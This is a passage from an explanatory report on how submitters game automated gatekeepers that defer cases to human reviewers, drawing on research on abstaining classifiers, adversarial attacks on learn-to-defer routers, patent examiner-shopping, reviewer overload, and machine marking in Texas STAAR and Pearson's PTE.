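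*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) was the first to show that the share of submissions that end in error can shrink toward zero for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension, without knowledge of the honest population. Its limit on mistakes and wrong abstentions combined grows roughly like d² · T^(3/4), where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of submissions. Blanchard and colleagues later reduced this to √(dT), the best possible rate. With d = 10 and a million submissions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the newer limit is about 3,200, while the older one is about 3.2 million, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of submissions.

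Both results cover attackers who choose all their submissions in advance. Yu and Blanchard leave open the general case for adaptive attackers, such as submitters who watch what the gatekeeper approves. Blanchard and colleagues have a bound for adaptive attackers when the rule is linear, but it includes a term that grows like p⁵ · log⁵ T, where p is the number of features and T is the number of submissions. With ten features and a million submissions, that term is about 50 billion, so the bound is not useful at that scale.

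Wrong labels make the problem harder too. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects errors in the 2023 proofs and extends the approach to labels that are wrong at random. Because a single label can no longer rule anything out, the system collects a group of labels before discarding the rules that fit much worse than the best one. Heinzler proves a guarantee only for a threshold on a single score, with a known population of honest submissions. The system is expected to make at most one mistake relative to the true threshold. But if 10% of labels are wrong, the upper limit on wrong abstentions in a million submissions is about 28,000, compared with 28 when all labels are right.

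### When the right answers come only from reviewers

The sequential guarantees assume that the system learns the right answer after every decision, or at least after every verdict it gives. In a deferral scheme, however, a reviewer supplies the answer only when the system abstains. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) analyse this situation for attackers who adapt to everything the system has done.

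Their system starts with N candidate rules, each of which can approve, reject or abstain, and drops any rule that a reviewer's answer proves wrong. While the remaining rules agree, it follows them. When they disagree, it abstains with a fixed probability p and otherwise gives the verdict of one of the rules that does not abstain. The attacker cannot predict the random choice, so a bad rule survives for only about 1/p mistakes on average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

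mistakes ≤ 9N · log(2N/δ) / p.

The number of extra abstentions is at most slightly more than pT. With ten rules, a million submissions, p = 10% and δ = 5%, the limits are about 5,400 mistakes and 101,000 extra abstentions. Lowering p reduces the extra abstentions but raises the limit on mistakes in proportion. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve on how this trade-off scales with the number of submissions, even if nobody is attacking.

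Unlike the other guarantees, this one doesn't require a rule that can judge every submission correctly. "Extra" abstentions are those beyond what the best error-free rule would make, and an error-free rule always exists because one of the candidate rules always abstains. If crafted submissions look exactly like good ones, the only error-free rule may be one that defers every submission of that type, including honest ones. The operator then stays safe by giving up much of the coverage it wanted.

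### Detecting an altered input is nearly as hard as judging it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers attackers who can alter an input only up to a given distance, such as a maximum change to each pixel of an image. A classifier is robust on an input if it correctly classifies the original and every altered version within that distance. A detector can also abstain, so it is robust if it correctly classifies the original and either correctly classifies or abstains on each altered version.

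This is harder than it sounds, because Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector robust up to distance ε can build a classifier at least as robust up to ε/2. If the detector gives an answer, the classifier copies it. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for an input the detector doesn't abstain on, and copies that answer. The search always succeeds when the detector is robust, because the unaltered original is within ε/2. Whatever it finds is also at most ε from the original, where the detector never gives a wrong answer. Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the option to abstain likewise at most doubled the change an attacker needed.

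The search would be far too slow to use in practice with a neural network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit classifiers' robustness more than a lack of computing power does. A detector is therefore suspect if it performs far better than the best classifiers do at half the distance.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector supposedly handled 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under alterations up to a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier was correct on only 30% at half that distance. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to fool the detector itself, and later attacks broke many of them.

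Results closely match the theory when robustness is mathematically proven. A detector with proven robustness handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and a classifier with proven robustness handled 39% when the limit was 4 levels. Both fall far short of what an operator with a 1% error limit needs.

### How both results can be true

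Goldwasser and colleagues allow unlimited alterations and still keep errors rare, while Tramèr finds that abstaining barely helps against small ones. The main difference is whether the attacker or the system acts last. In Tramèr's setting, the operator fixes the detector and the attacker then looks for the worst version of each input. In the batch setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker submits first and the system then decides where to abstain. An attacker who learned that choice could find new inputs that cause errors, but would have to send them in a later batch, and the system would choose again for that batch. The sequential methods also keep changing, because each mistake rules out some of the possible rules.

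The two settings also define the right answer differently. Tramèr's detector must never give an altered input a different verdict from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues judge the altered input on its own merits, so a submission that has really improved should pass. This second definition is better for most gatekeepers, but it requires a rule that works for judging quality in inputs unlike any in the training data.

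Tramèr's analysis applies to a fixed neural network that answers within seconds. Switching to batches would not automatically give the network the stronger guarantee, because a large network's VC dimension can be in the millions. At a VC dimension of one million, the equal-rates limit from Goldwasser and colleagues falls below 100% only after more than 50 million labelled submissions. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which studies the batch setting with a fixed penalty for each abstention, acknowledges that its algorithms are not robust to small alterations, though they may at least abstain on altered inputs.

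An operator could still use the simple batch method without its guarantee. At the end of each day, it could train a model to distinguish that day's submissions from those in the original test, then defer the ones that stand out. This would catch a large group of near-identical forgeries, but it would also defer honest submissions that use a new template, and submitters would no longer get answers within seconds.

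### Training a model to resist altered inputs

The usual practical defence is adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly alters each training example to make the current model fail, and the model learns from the altered versions. Tramèr writes that, among defences tested by experiment but not proven, only adversarial training has lasted. But it trains the model to answer correctly, and a deferral scheme also needs the model to have low confidence in its wrong answers.

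*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) explains how adversarial training can make a model more accurate on altered inputs overall but less accurate on those about which it is most confident. Suppose one model gets 600 of 1,000 altered inputs right, including 450 of the 500 about which it is most confident. Adversarial training produces another that gets 700 right, but only 400 of its most confident 500. If the operator lets each model decide only its most confident 500, the error rate on those decisions is 10% for the first model and 20% for the second.

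The method in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* therefore trains the model's uncertainty estimate as well as its answer. The model outputs an amount of evidence for each class and uses these amounts to calculate both. One part of the training loss rewards correct, well-supported answers on unaltered inputs, and another penalises differences between the evidence for an altered input and the evidence for the original. The goal is to minimise the error rate among the altered inputs that the model decides, at a coverage chosen in advance.

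Even a detector that performs as claimed can send many honest submissions to human review. One detector that Tramèr examined, published in 2021, was claimed to miss at most 19% of altered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flag at most 20% of clean ones. If an operator added a detector with exactly those rates to the running example, after submitters had learned to get 300 bad submissions approved, it would send 243 of them to human review, along with a fifth of the other 7,000 automatic approvals. Selective risk would fall from 4.6% to 1.5%, still above a limit of 1%, and the human queue would grow from 2,700 to 4,343. Tramèr doubts that the detector was even that good, because its claimed results imply a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance where the best known one reached 10%.

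## Can submitters steer cases to a weaker reviewer or overload the human ones?

Submitters can do both. If they can predict how the system assigns cases, they can alter a submission to reach a more lenient reviewer. If enough borderline submissions arrive, reviewers have less time for each one. Selective risk may not change, because it doesn't count bad submissions that people approve. Most ways of making the gatekeeper safer send more cases to people, so they work only if those people are competent and have time to read each case.

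### What a good reviewer adds

Mortgage records from a large European bank show how much human review can add to an automatic filter. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011. A loan officer entered the data, and the system calculated a rating and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the property's value). Officers could grant "green" applications on their own. "Yellow" applications (11%) also needed a risk manager's approval, and the system rejected "red" ones (less than 1%).

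The officers' pay depended on how much they lent. Risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. They never spoke to customers, but they read all the documents, could question the officer by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. They approved about 80% of the applications they saw.

Within two years, 3.18% of yellow loans defaulted, compared with 2.81% of green ones, but the yellow loans were riskier to begin with. Berg therefore used a rule change from May 2009, when the bank extended review to some poorly rated applications that officers could previously grant alone. The odds of default on these loans fell by almost 60% relative to loans not covered by the change. Berg also compared loans just above and just below the new rating cut-off. There, review reduced the odds of default by 66%, which lowered the default rate from about 4.4% to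 1.6%.

Loan officers could try to avoid review by changing the data they entered, as officers did to get past the cut-off in the study of repeated scoring attempts. Berg could check for this because the records included each officer's first entries. When Berg classified loans by those entries, the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Part of the improvement came from lending less, since only 28% of yellow applications led to a loan, compared with 43% of green ones. But refusing applications at random would not have lowered the default rate, and Berg roughly estimates that the refused loans would have defaulted about four times as often as the accepted ones. The effect was no larger when the loan officer was inexperienced, so Berg attributes it to the managers' opposing incentives rather than their greater experience.

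The bank's arrangement also made steering difficult. Each risk manager covered particular branches, so a loan officer always dealt with the same one and couldn't look for someone more lenient.

### Misleading a learned router

A system that learns to defer can choose among several reviewers as well as between a model and a person. The router, which makes this choice, is itself a model that reads the submission, so submitters can try to mislead it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, tested this on CIFAR-100 images with a classifier and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on certain categories and guessed on the rest. The experts knew 58, 47 and 5 of the 100 categories, so the third was almost useless. The classifier alone was right on 61.0% of images, and routing each image to the classifier or expert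 that seemed best raised this to 72.8%.

The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An untargeted attack is meant to make the router choose any decision-maker except the best one, while a targeted attack is meant to make it choose a particular one. The changes affected only the router, and the experts and the classifier gave the same answers as before.

| Attack | Accuracy with standard router | Accuracy with robust router |
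|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steered to the classifier (61.0% alone) | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Steered to expert 1 (53.9% alone) | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steered to expert 2 (45.1% alone) | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steered to expert 3 (5.8% alone) | 13.4% | 64.8% |

With the standard router, attackers who steered cases to a chosen decision-maker brought the system's accuracy close to that decision-maker's. The extra experts became a liability because the attackers could pick the least accurate one.

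Montreuil and colleagues trained the robust router to keep its preferences stable when the input changes slightly. For each possible choice, the training loss is roughly

ordinary loss + ν · max ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖.

Δ(x) lists the gaps between that choice's score and the other choices' scores on the original input x. The maximum is taken over every altered input x′ within the allowed distance, and ν sets how heavily training penalises instability. This robust training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 5.8 points. In two other tests, on predicting house prices and finding objects in photographs, it protected the router with almost no loss of performance on unaltered inputs.

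Whether to use the robust router on the images depends on how common attacks are. If a is the share of submissions that carry the untargeted attack, the standard router's accuracy is (72.8 − 55.6a)% and the robust router's is (67.0 − 17.2a)%. The standard router is more accurate when a is below about 15%. Above 35%, both are less accurate than letting the classifier decide everything, which gives 61.0%. That last comparison is too favorable to the classifier, because a real attacker would try to mislead it too.

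The test also favours the attacker because the attack uses the router's internal calculations, which most submitters cannot see, and makes changes too small for a person to notice. Someone who submits a contract or a code change has to alter words or instructions that a reviewer will read. The simulated experts had unlimited time. Montreuil and colleagues mention overloading experts as a threat and describe an attacker who steers cases to a partner paid per case, but their experiments measure only the quality of the answers.

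### Choosing a patent examiner

Patent applicants have tried to steer their cases with ordinary wording for much longer. The US patent office sends each application to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who cover one field of technology. According to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014), the unit's supervisor then usually assigns the application to an examiner at random. Applicants therefore have more influence over which unit gets their application than over which examiner reviews it.

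In *An Old Trick in the Patent Book*, Crouch (2026) describes "targeted drafting", which means wording a patent application so that it reaches a favourable unit. Crouch's example is Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone application, which Bell titled "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later alleged that Bell had kept the wording vague on purpose and that, as a result, the examiner never searched for earlier work on transmitting speech. Bell got the patent three weeks after filing, and it survived the challenge.

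Modern patent drafters particularly want to avoid class 705, the category for business methods. Applications in this class became harder to defend after the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, which limited patents on abstract ideas carried out by computer. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) describes how drafters can avoid the class by emphasising the invention's technical aspects in the title, abstract and first independent claim. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) warns that a thin technical description can still land an application in class 705, and that similar applications can easily go to very different units.

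Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice* does not show how much of the fall came from this behaviour. Inventors may also have filed fewer business method applications because they expected to lose, and the total does not separate those who gave up from those who reworded their applications.

An applicant can also refile through a continuation, a new application based on an earlier one, which may go to a different examiner. The podcast episode *Can I Please Get A New Patent Examiner?* describes this as difficult but says it has worked for some attorneys who used prediction software from LexisNexis. LexisNexis' *Strategic Drafting With Patent Analytics Tools* claims more broadly that the company's software can suggest language to include or leave out so that a draft reaches a more favourable unit. In September 2026, two other firms announced that they had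 connected more than two decades of data on examiners and art units to an AI tool for patent work, according to IPWatchdog's *Juristat and Solve Intelligence Partner to Bring Real USPTO Prosecution Data Into...* (2026). All of this is marketing, which suggests that applicants will pay for help with steering but doesn't establish how often the steering succeeds.

*Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?* (Barber and Diestre, 2022) provides better evidence, using 9,763 US applications from 2000 to 2006. Applicants disclose earlier patents related to their invention, and Barber and Diestre argue that these citations influence who examines the application. Before the office chose an examiner, firms were more likely to cite patents that lenient examiners had handled. They tended to hold back citations to patents handled by tough examiners until after the choice. This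 would achieve nothing if assignment were completely random, so either the office deviates from random assignment more than Frakes and Wasserman suggest or some firms were wasting their effort.

The pattern appeared among the firms with the most to gain, those developing strategically important technology in fields crowded with other companies' patents, and mainly where lawsuits were rare. Lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which courts are more likely to invalidate, so the prospect of a lawsuit makes a lenient examiner less attractive. More generally, approval is worth less to a submitter if someone is likely to check it later.

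Applicants with good inventions may also want a lenient examiner. Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, finds that patents from lenient examiners tend to be broader and more valuable to their owners, and that share prices react more strongly when the office grants them. An operator therefore can't assume that everyone who steers toward a lenient reviewer has a bad submission.

### What examiners do with less time

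Frakes and Wasserman examined what happens when the same examiner has less time, using 1.4 million patent applications that the US office had decided by July 2012. Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on an application, but each promotion cuts the allotted time by 10% to 15% because the office expects examiners in higher pay grades to work faster. For an artificial intelligence patent application, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours at one of the lower grades to 23.4 at the highest grade in the study.

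Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, so they could rule out the explanation that lenient examiners are the ones who get promoted, and they controlled for years of experience. As the allotted time fell by about half, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take particularly long to write because they require combining several earlier documents. The additional patents appeared to be worse, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

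Some promotions also reduce supervision, which could explain part of the rise. Frakes and Wasserman separated the two effects by comparing these promotions with ones that reduce the allotted time but leave supervision unchanged.

Two other studies have similar findings. Oh and Kim (2017), in *Examination workloads, grant decision bias and examination quality of patent office*, find that examiners with heavier workloads are more likely to grant, and that appeals overturn more of their grants and fewer of their refusals. This suggests a bias toward granting rather than more random mistakes, which would lead appeals to overturn more of both. Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022), in *Patent quality, firm value, and investor underreaction*, find that busy examiners allow patents of significantly lower quality, though experience reduces the effect.

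Patent law helps explain why the errors lean towards approval. An application counts as valid until the examiner gives a reason to reject it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. An operator can reverse this default by requiring reviewers to record a reason for approving. Hurried reviewers would then delay or reject more good submissions but approve fewer bad ones.

In 2026, the US patent office was using AI to support examiners rather than to decide for them. *The AI-Enabled Patent Office* (IPWatchdog, 2026), a notice for a webinar sponsored by an AI vendor, lists tasks such as interpreting claims and comparing them with earlier inventions. In October, the acting commissioner for patents said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Two weeks later, Congress's audit office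 found that the patent office could not sustain its backlog-reduction goals if staff remained under strain and kept leaving (Brachmann, 2026, *USPTO’s Backlog Reduction Goals Unsustainable if Workforce Strain, Examiner Attrition Continue*).

Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests to continue examining existing applications have risen sharply, and links this partly to the office's progress in reducing the backlog of new applications.

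### When 1,500 extra submissions arrive

Suppose the 10,000 submissions in the running example are one week's intake. Reviewing the 3,000 deferrals at 20 minutes each takes 25 reviewers a full 40-hour week. At that pace, they approve 5% of the bad submissions, or 48 of the 965. Now suppose 1,500 extra borderline submissions arrive every week, 500 of them bad, and the gatekeeper defers them all. The weekly queue grows to 4,500, including 1,465 bad submissions.

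The operator could ask reviewers to work faster, cutting the time per case by a third to just over 13 minutes. Going by the patent data, this would raise the approval rate by very roughly 5 to 11 percentage points, if equal percentage cuts in time have equal effects. At 5 points, reviewers would approve 225 more submissions a week. If these are all bad, they would approve 298 bad submissions a week in total. At 11 points, the total would be 568. Code reviewers or claims handlers may respond differently from patent examiners, especially if they don't have to approve whatever they can't fault.

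The operator could instead keep reviews at 20 minutes and let the backlog grow by 1,500 cases a week. After ten weeks, 15,000 cases are waiting and a new deferral takes five weeks to reach a reviewer. The longer wait adds almost no bad approvals at first, but it gives honest submitters a stronger reason to alter their work, and some will stop submitting. In the earlier model with squared costs, a delay that lowers the value of a deferral from 0.9 to 0.5 of an approval's value more than doubles how much they will change a submission to avoid the queue.

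Lowering the approval threshold until the queue is back to 3,000 would automatically approve another 1,500 submissions. If the extra submissions in the queue score just below the old threshold, they are the ones that would pass.

| Response | Bad submissions the gatekeeper approves | Selective risk | Bad submissions people approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra submissions | 35 | 0.5% | 48 | 83 |
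| Shorter reviews (5-point effect) | 35 | 0.5% | 298 | 333 |
| Growing backlog | 35 | 0.5% | 49 | 84 |
| Lower threshold | 535 | 6.3% | 48 | 583 |

Lowering the threshold would keep selective risk within a 1% limit only if at most 50 (about 3%) of the 1,500 newly approved submissions were bad. With shorter reviews, selective risk stays at 0.5%, but the total number of bad approvals quadruples. To notice this, the operator would have to check a sample of the reviewers' decisions as well as the gatekeeper's.

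Such a flood can happen without anyone planning it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, an order to produce more code caused one. A submitter could also cause one deliberately by sending in filler. With shorter reviews, the chance that a reviewer approves a given bad submission rises from 5% to about 20%, so the filler helps the submitter even if reviewers approve none of it. The filler can be good work, because that takes time to review too.

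### Deferral with a limit on reviews

Standard learning to defer doesn't address this problem because it looks for the best decision-maker for each case separately, as Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Their example is a team that checks online purchases for fraud and can review only about 5% of them. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, the system sends that analyst every deferred case. The team would make fewer mistakes if the best analyst took only the hardest cases.

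A limit on the number of reviews changes the rule in a simple way. For each case i, let bᵢ be the expected loss if the model decides minus the expected loss if a person does. If reviewers can handle B cases, the lowest total loss comes from giving them the B cases with the largest bᵢ. This is the same as deferring whenever

bᵢ > λ,

where the operator sets λ just high enough for B cases to qualify. λ plays the part of the fee per review in the learning-to-defer loss, except that it rises when the queue is full.

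This rule gives submitters a new way to avoid review. They can send decoys that look even more doubtful than their real submission, which take up the review slots and push the real submission below λ. The gatekeeper then decides the real submission itself, and if it approves whatever it doesn't defer, the submission passes however low the gatekeeper's confidence. An operator with a safety limit should therefore keep the approval threshold fixed and use the ranking only to decide which deferred cases people read first. The rest have to wait, or the operator has to reject them without review.

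Falling back on the model is especially risky if it was trained jointly with the deferral rule, because that training can neglect the cases meant for human reviewers. Leitão and colleagues warn that such a system will perform badly if reviewers become unavailable. If a surge of submissions overloaded the reviewers, the model would have to decide the cases it was trained to defer.

In 2022, Leitão and colleagues wrote that the field was overlooking reviewer capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* does include it, but its penalties only make the system use reviewers' time more efficiently and don't stop submitters from using that time up.

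Matching cases to reviewers by skill also makes steering more rewarding. Suppose two reviewers can each handle 100 cases, and the intake consists of 100 hard cases and 100 easy ones. Reviewer A gets 5% of hard cases and 1% of easy cases wrong, while reviewer B gets 30% and 2% wrong. Giving A all the hard cases leads to 7 errors in total, compared with 19 if the operator assigns cases at random. Now suppose submitters disguise x of the hard cases as easy ones, so that these go to B and an equal number of easy cases go to A. The number of errors becomes

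7 + 0.24x.

Matching by skill is better than random assignment until submitters disguise half of the hard cases. If they disguise all of them, there are 31 errors. The operator can lower that number by training B or by not assigning B any case whose difficulty a submitter can easily hide.

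## What have machine-marked examinations recorded?

Texas has published detailed results on deferral in its state school tests, and the education company Pearson has described years of gaming in its English test, but neither record shows that deferral catches gaming. Texas measured how well machine and human scores agree, but did not test whether students were exploiting the machine. Pearson used a separate detector and extra human marking to catch candidates reciting memorised answers. It does not report catching any of them through its scoring system's low confidence in their answers.

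Examiners award points instead of approving or rejecting, so the closest equivalent of a false approval is a score higher than the answer deserves. Exams also limit what students can learn about how answers are scored. In Texas, for example, students answer each question once and get their scores weeks later.

### How Texas divides the marking

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated scoring engine for most written answers in its state tests, STAAR. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), officials estimated that using only human markers would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The engine uses features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning to predict the score a human marker would give, and is not a chatbot.

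The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9,690,388 answers in reading and writing tests, from grade 3 to grade 10. Each test had two short-answer questions, worth one and two points, and an essay. The marking worked as follows:

1. Before the tests, the engine's developer, Cambium Assessment, trained it on human-marked answers from earlier trials of the same questions.
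2. The engine scored every answer. It gave an automatic zero to answers that were blank, too short, mainly in Spanish, mostly repeated text or a refusal such as "I don't know", and to essays copied mainly from the test itself. Nobody read these answers.
3. About 10% of the remaining answers went to people at random.
4. Answers full of unfamiliar words went to expert markers. So did essays with odd machine scores, such as a very short essay that scored above the minimum.
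5. A separate model estimated how likely each machine score was to match a human one. Answers below the 10th percentile on this measure went to people.
6. A few days after the tests ended, Cambium retrained the engine on human scores from the random sample and scored every answer again. Any answers that the new version flagged as unusual or low-confidence also went to people.

Whenever a person marked an answer, the human score was final. The markers did not see the machine's score.

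| Route | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| All answers sent to people | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |
| Scored by machine alone | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The low-confidence share is well above 10% because an answer went to a person if either version of the engine flagged it. The threshold is a percentile, so the retrained version would still flag only about a tenth of the answers even if all of them became harder to score.

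Retraining partly addresses the problem of a changing population. The version that produced the final scores was trained on that year's answers, and students couldn't adapt to it because it didn't exist until they had finished. Goldwasser and colleagues' batch method has the same advantage. Students in later years can still adapt to what they hear about the engine. The retraining also used only about a quarter of the random sample, because Cambium needed the human scores early.

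None of these checks cover the automatic zeros, which made up about 10% of essays and just under 2% of short answers. The random sample was drawn from the other answers, so it cannot show how many of the zeros were wrong. An undeserved zero harms an honest student and doesn't help anyone who games the test.

### Does low confidence identify the right answers?

Cambium evaluated its own engine by comparing the engine's scores with the final human scores. The table averages the results over the eight questions of each type.

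| Exact agreement | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| One-point answers: two people | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| One-point answers: machine and person | 95.7% | 84.7% |
| Two-point answers: two people | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| Two-point answers: machine and person | 78.5% | 60.4% |
| Essays, language conventions (0 to 4): machine and person | 57.9% | 38.0% |
| Essays, ideas (0 to 6): machine and person | 53.8% | 38.4% |

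In the random sample, the machine matched the human score on short answers slightly more often than two human markers matched each other. In the low-confidence sample, it did so less often than they did. The confidence score therefore picks out answers that are especially hard for the machine. Human markers also agree less on these answers, so deferral gives people the answers they mark less consistently.

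Most disagreements between machine and human essay scores were small. In the random sample, the scores differed by more than one point on about 9% of essays for conventions and 10% for ideas. In the low-confidence sample, they differed by that much on 17% and 18%.

These results also allow a rough estimate of agreement on the short answers that the machine decided alone. The random sample was drawn regardless of confidence, so about 19% of it should be low-confidence answers. Agreement was 87.1% across the whole random sample and 72.5% on low-confidence answers, which implies about 90% on the rest. The remaining 10% are not necessarily errors, because two people disagreed on 15% of the short answers in the random sample.

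Average agreement could also be high even if some students gamed the marking. Suppose 1% of students found a way to get an undeserved point on a question. Even if human markers gave the right score every time, agreement would fall by no more than one percentage point, which is less than the ordinary variation between questions. If the trick also fooled human markers, agreement wouldn't fall at all.

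The Texas results give direct evidence only on crude ways of gaming the engine. Repeated text accounted for so few answers that the share rounds to zero. The engine gave zeros to about 126,000 essays, or 3.9%, for copying from the passage, question or instructions. The rate was highest in grades 3 and 4, at 5.4% and 6.1%, which suggests that many of these essays came from young children who struggled to write rather than students trying to fool the engine.

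### What have later rescoring requests shown?

The Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page lists no separate study of automated scoring after spring 2024. The best-known later figures come from schools that asked for human rescoring. By late July 2025, they had submitted about 21,600 tests, and 28% had received higher scores, according to the News-Journal. In Dallas, 35% of 5,420 scores rose.

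Rescoring requests nearly tripled the following year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). Schools made 64,489 requests in spring 2026, and more than 13,300 reading scores went up, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). That is about 21% of requests, a lower share than in 2025. The share may have fallen because schools sent their strongest cases first and then moved on to weaker ones.

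These percentages don't measure the engine's error rate, because schools choose which tests to submit and Texas doesn't let a score fall on review. Each request costs $50 unless the score rises, so schools have a reason to send only answers that look underscored. People also gave some of the original scores. In 2026, machines had given 58% of the scores that rose on review and people 42%, although people mark only about a quarter of all answers. This doesn't show that people are less accurate, because deferral gives them the hardest answers.

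Several school districts sued over the tests and cited the rescoring figures, but the court rejected that argument. Its chief justice wrote that rescoring shows whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That reasoning is weaker when the differences are large and concentrated. About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring in 2025 received higher scores, and in Dallas nearly 40% of the third-grade cases rose by at least four points out of ten. Ordinary disagreement between markers seems unlikely to explain changes that large.

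The more serious limitation for studying gaming is that nobody asks for a review of a score that is too high, so a student who got undeserved points would never appear in these figures. An operator that relies on complaints will likewise learn about good submissions it wrongly refused but not about bad ones it approved.

A separate review in 2026 gave about 27,200 students extra credit. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the credit was for answers of a word, number or phrase, none of which the engine had marked.

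Some teachers have begun to prepare students for machine marking. In The Austin Chronicle's *making the grade*, an English teacher describes using AI to give feedback on a practice essay because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". Such feedback could help students write better, or it could teach them to include features that the engine scores highly. The state's agreement figures can't show which is happening.

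### Memorised answers in Pearson's English test

The Pearson Test of English Academic, or PTE, provides much better evidence of gaming. Its candidates need good scores to study, work or settle abroad, and an industry of coaches and websites tells them how to get them. The main account is *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), which Pearson published about its own test.

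When PTE launched in 2009, its automated scoring included what Pearson calls a content gatekeeper, a set of rules that gave zero to answers that were too short, completely off-topic, unintelligible or in another language. It did not select which answers should go to people.

Candidates learned to get past the machine marker with templates, which are memorised texts with gaps for a few words from the question. One essay template in circulation consists of long, formal sentences about a debate, with the topic inserted several times. A candidate can use it for almost any question without composing an argument. Another template, for describing a picture aloud, lists colours and numbers that the candidate can see. Some candidates choose these in advance, whether or not they appear in the picture.

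Early templates often produced irrelevant answers, which the content rules caught. Later templates could produce answers that looked relevant even to an expert. But thousands of other candidates could submit the same sentences, and neither the rules nor a person reading one answer at a time would necessarily detect the repetition.

In 2022, Pearson added a detector for gaming in essays and two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. It gives each answer a gaming score from 0 to 1 based on how much the answer resembles known templates, how much original content it contains and how coherent it is. An answer above a threshold automatically gets zero. Pearson set the threshold to keep wrongful zeros rare, so many doubtful answers did not get an automatic zero.

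To test the detector, pairs of people independently judged whether answers were gamed.

| | Essays | Spoken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Both people agreed | 1,530 (76.5%) | 823 (82.3%) |
| Detector flagged an answer both people had cleared | 16 | 0 |

Pearson then reviewed the 16 essays, found large amounts of known template text in all of them and concluded that the detector had flagged them correctly. Hughes and Clesham therefore count no confirmed false positives.

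This test may overstate the detector's accuracy. It leaves out 647 answers on which the two people disagreed, and these are probably the hardest to judge. The 16 essays are 1.04% of the 1,530 essays on which people agreed, including the gamed ones. If half of the 1,530 were honest, the detector flagged 2.1% of the honest ones before the review. The published figures do not show how many gamed answers the detector missed.

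Pearson expanded human marking in 2024, so people now score the content of every answer in the two speaking tasks alongside the automated system. A senior marker decides if the human marker and the system disagree. Markers also see whether the detector found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. Pearson responded to gaming in these tasks by adding human checks to every answer rather than moving a confidence threshold, and so gave up most of the savings that deferral is meant to provide.

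Showing markers the detector's result can alert them to a template they would have missed, since they may not know which ones are in circulation. But the result may also influence their judgement, and Pearson plans to train later versions of the detector on their decisions. If markers accept a mistake by the detector, it could end up in the training data. Texas avoids this by hiding the machine's score from its markers, but they also get no help in recognising memorised text.

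Pearson field-tested the new arrangement on 998 people. Speaking scores under the old and new methods had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicted the other. The markers did not see the detector's results in this test. The correlation suggests that human marking changes little for most candidates, but it provides little evidence about whether human marking catches the minority who use templates.

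### Why did the detector catch fewer templates over time?

In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) explain how a detector for templated essays works and report that each new version caught many templates at first, then fewer as candidates adapted. Most of the researchers work for Pearson, and they removed the dates and percentages from their graph of detection rates to protect company information.

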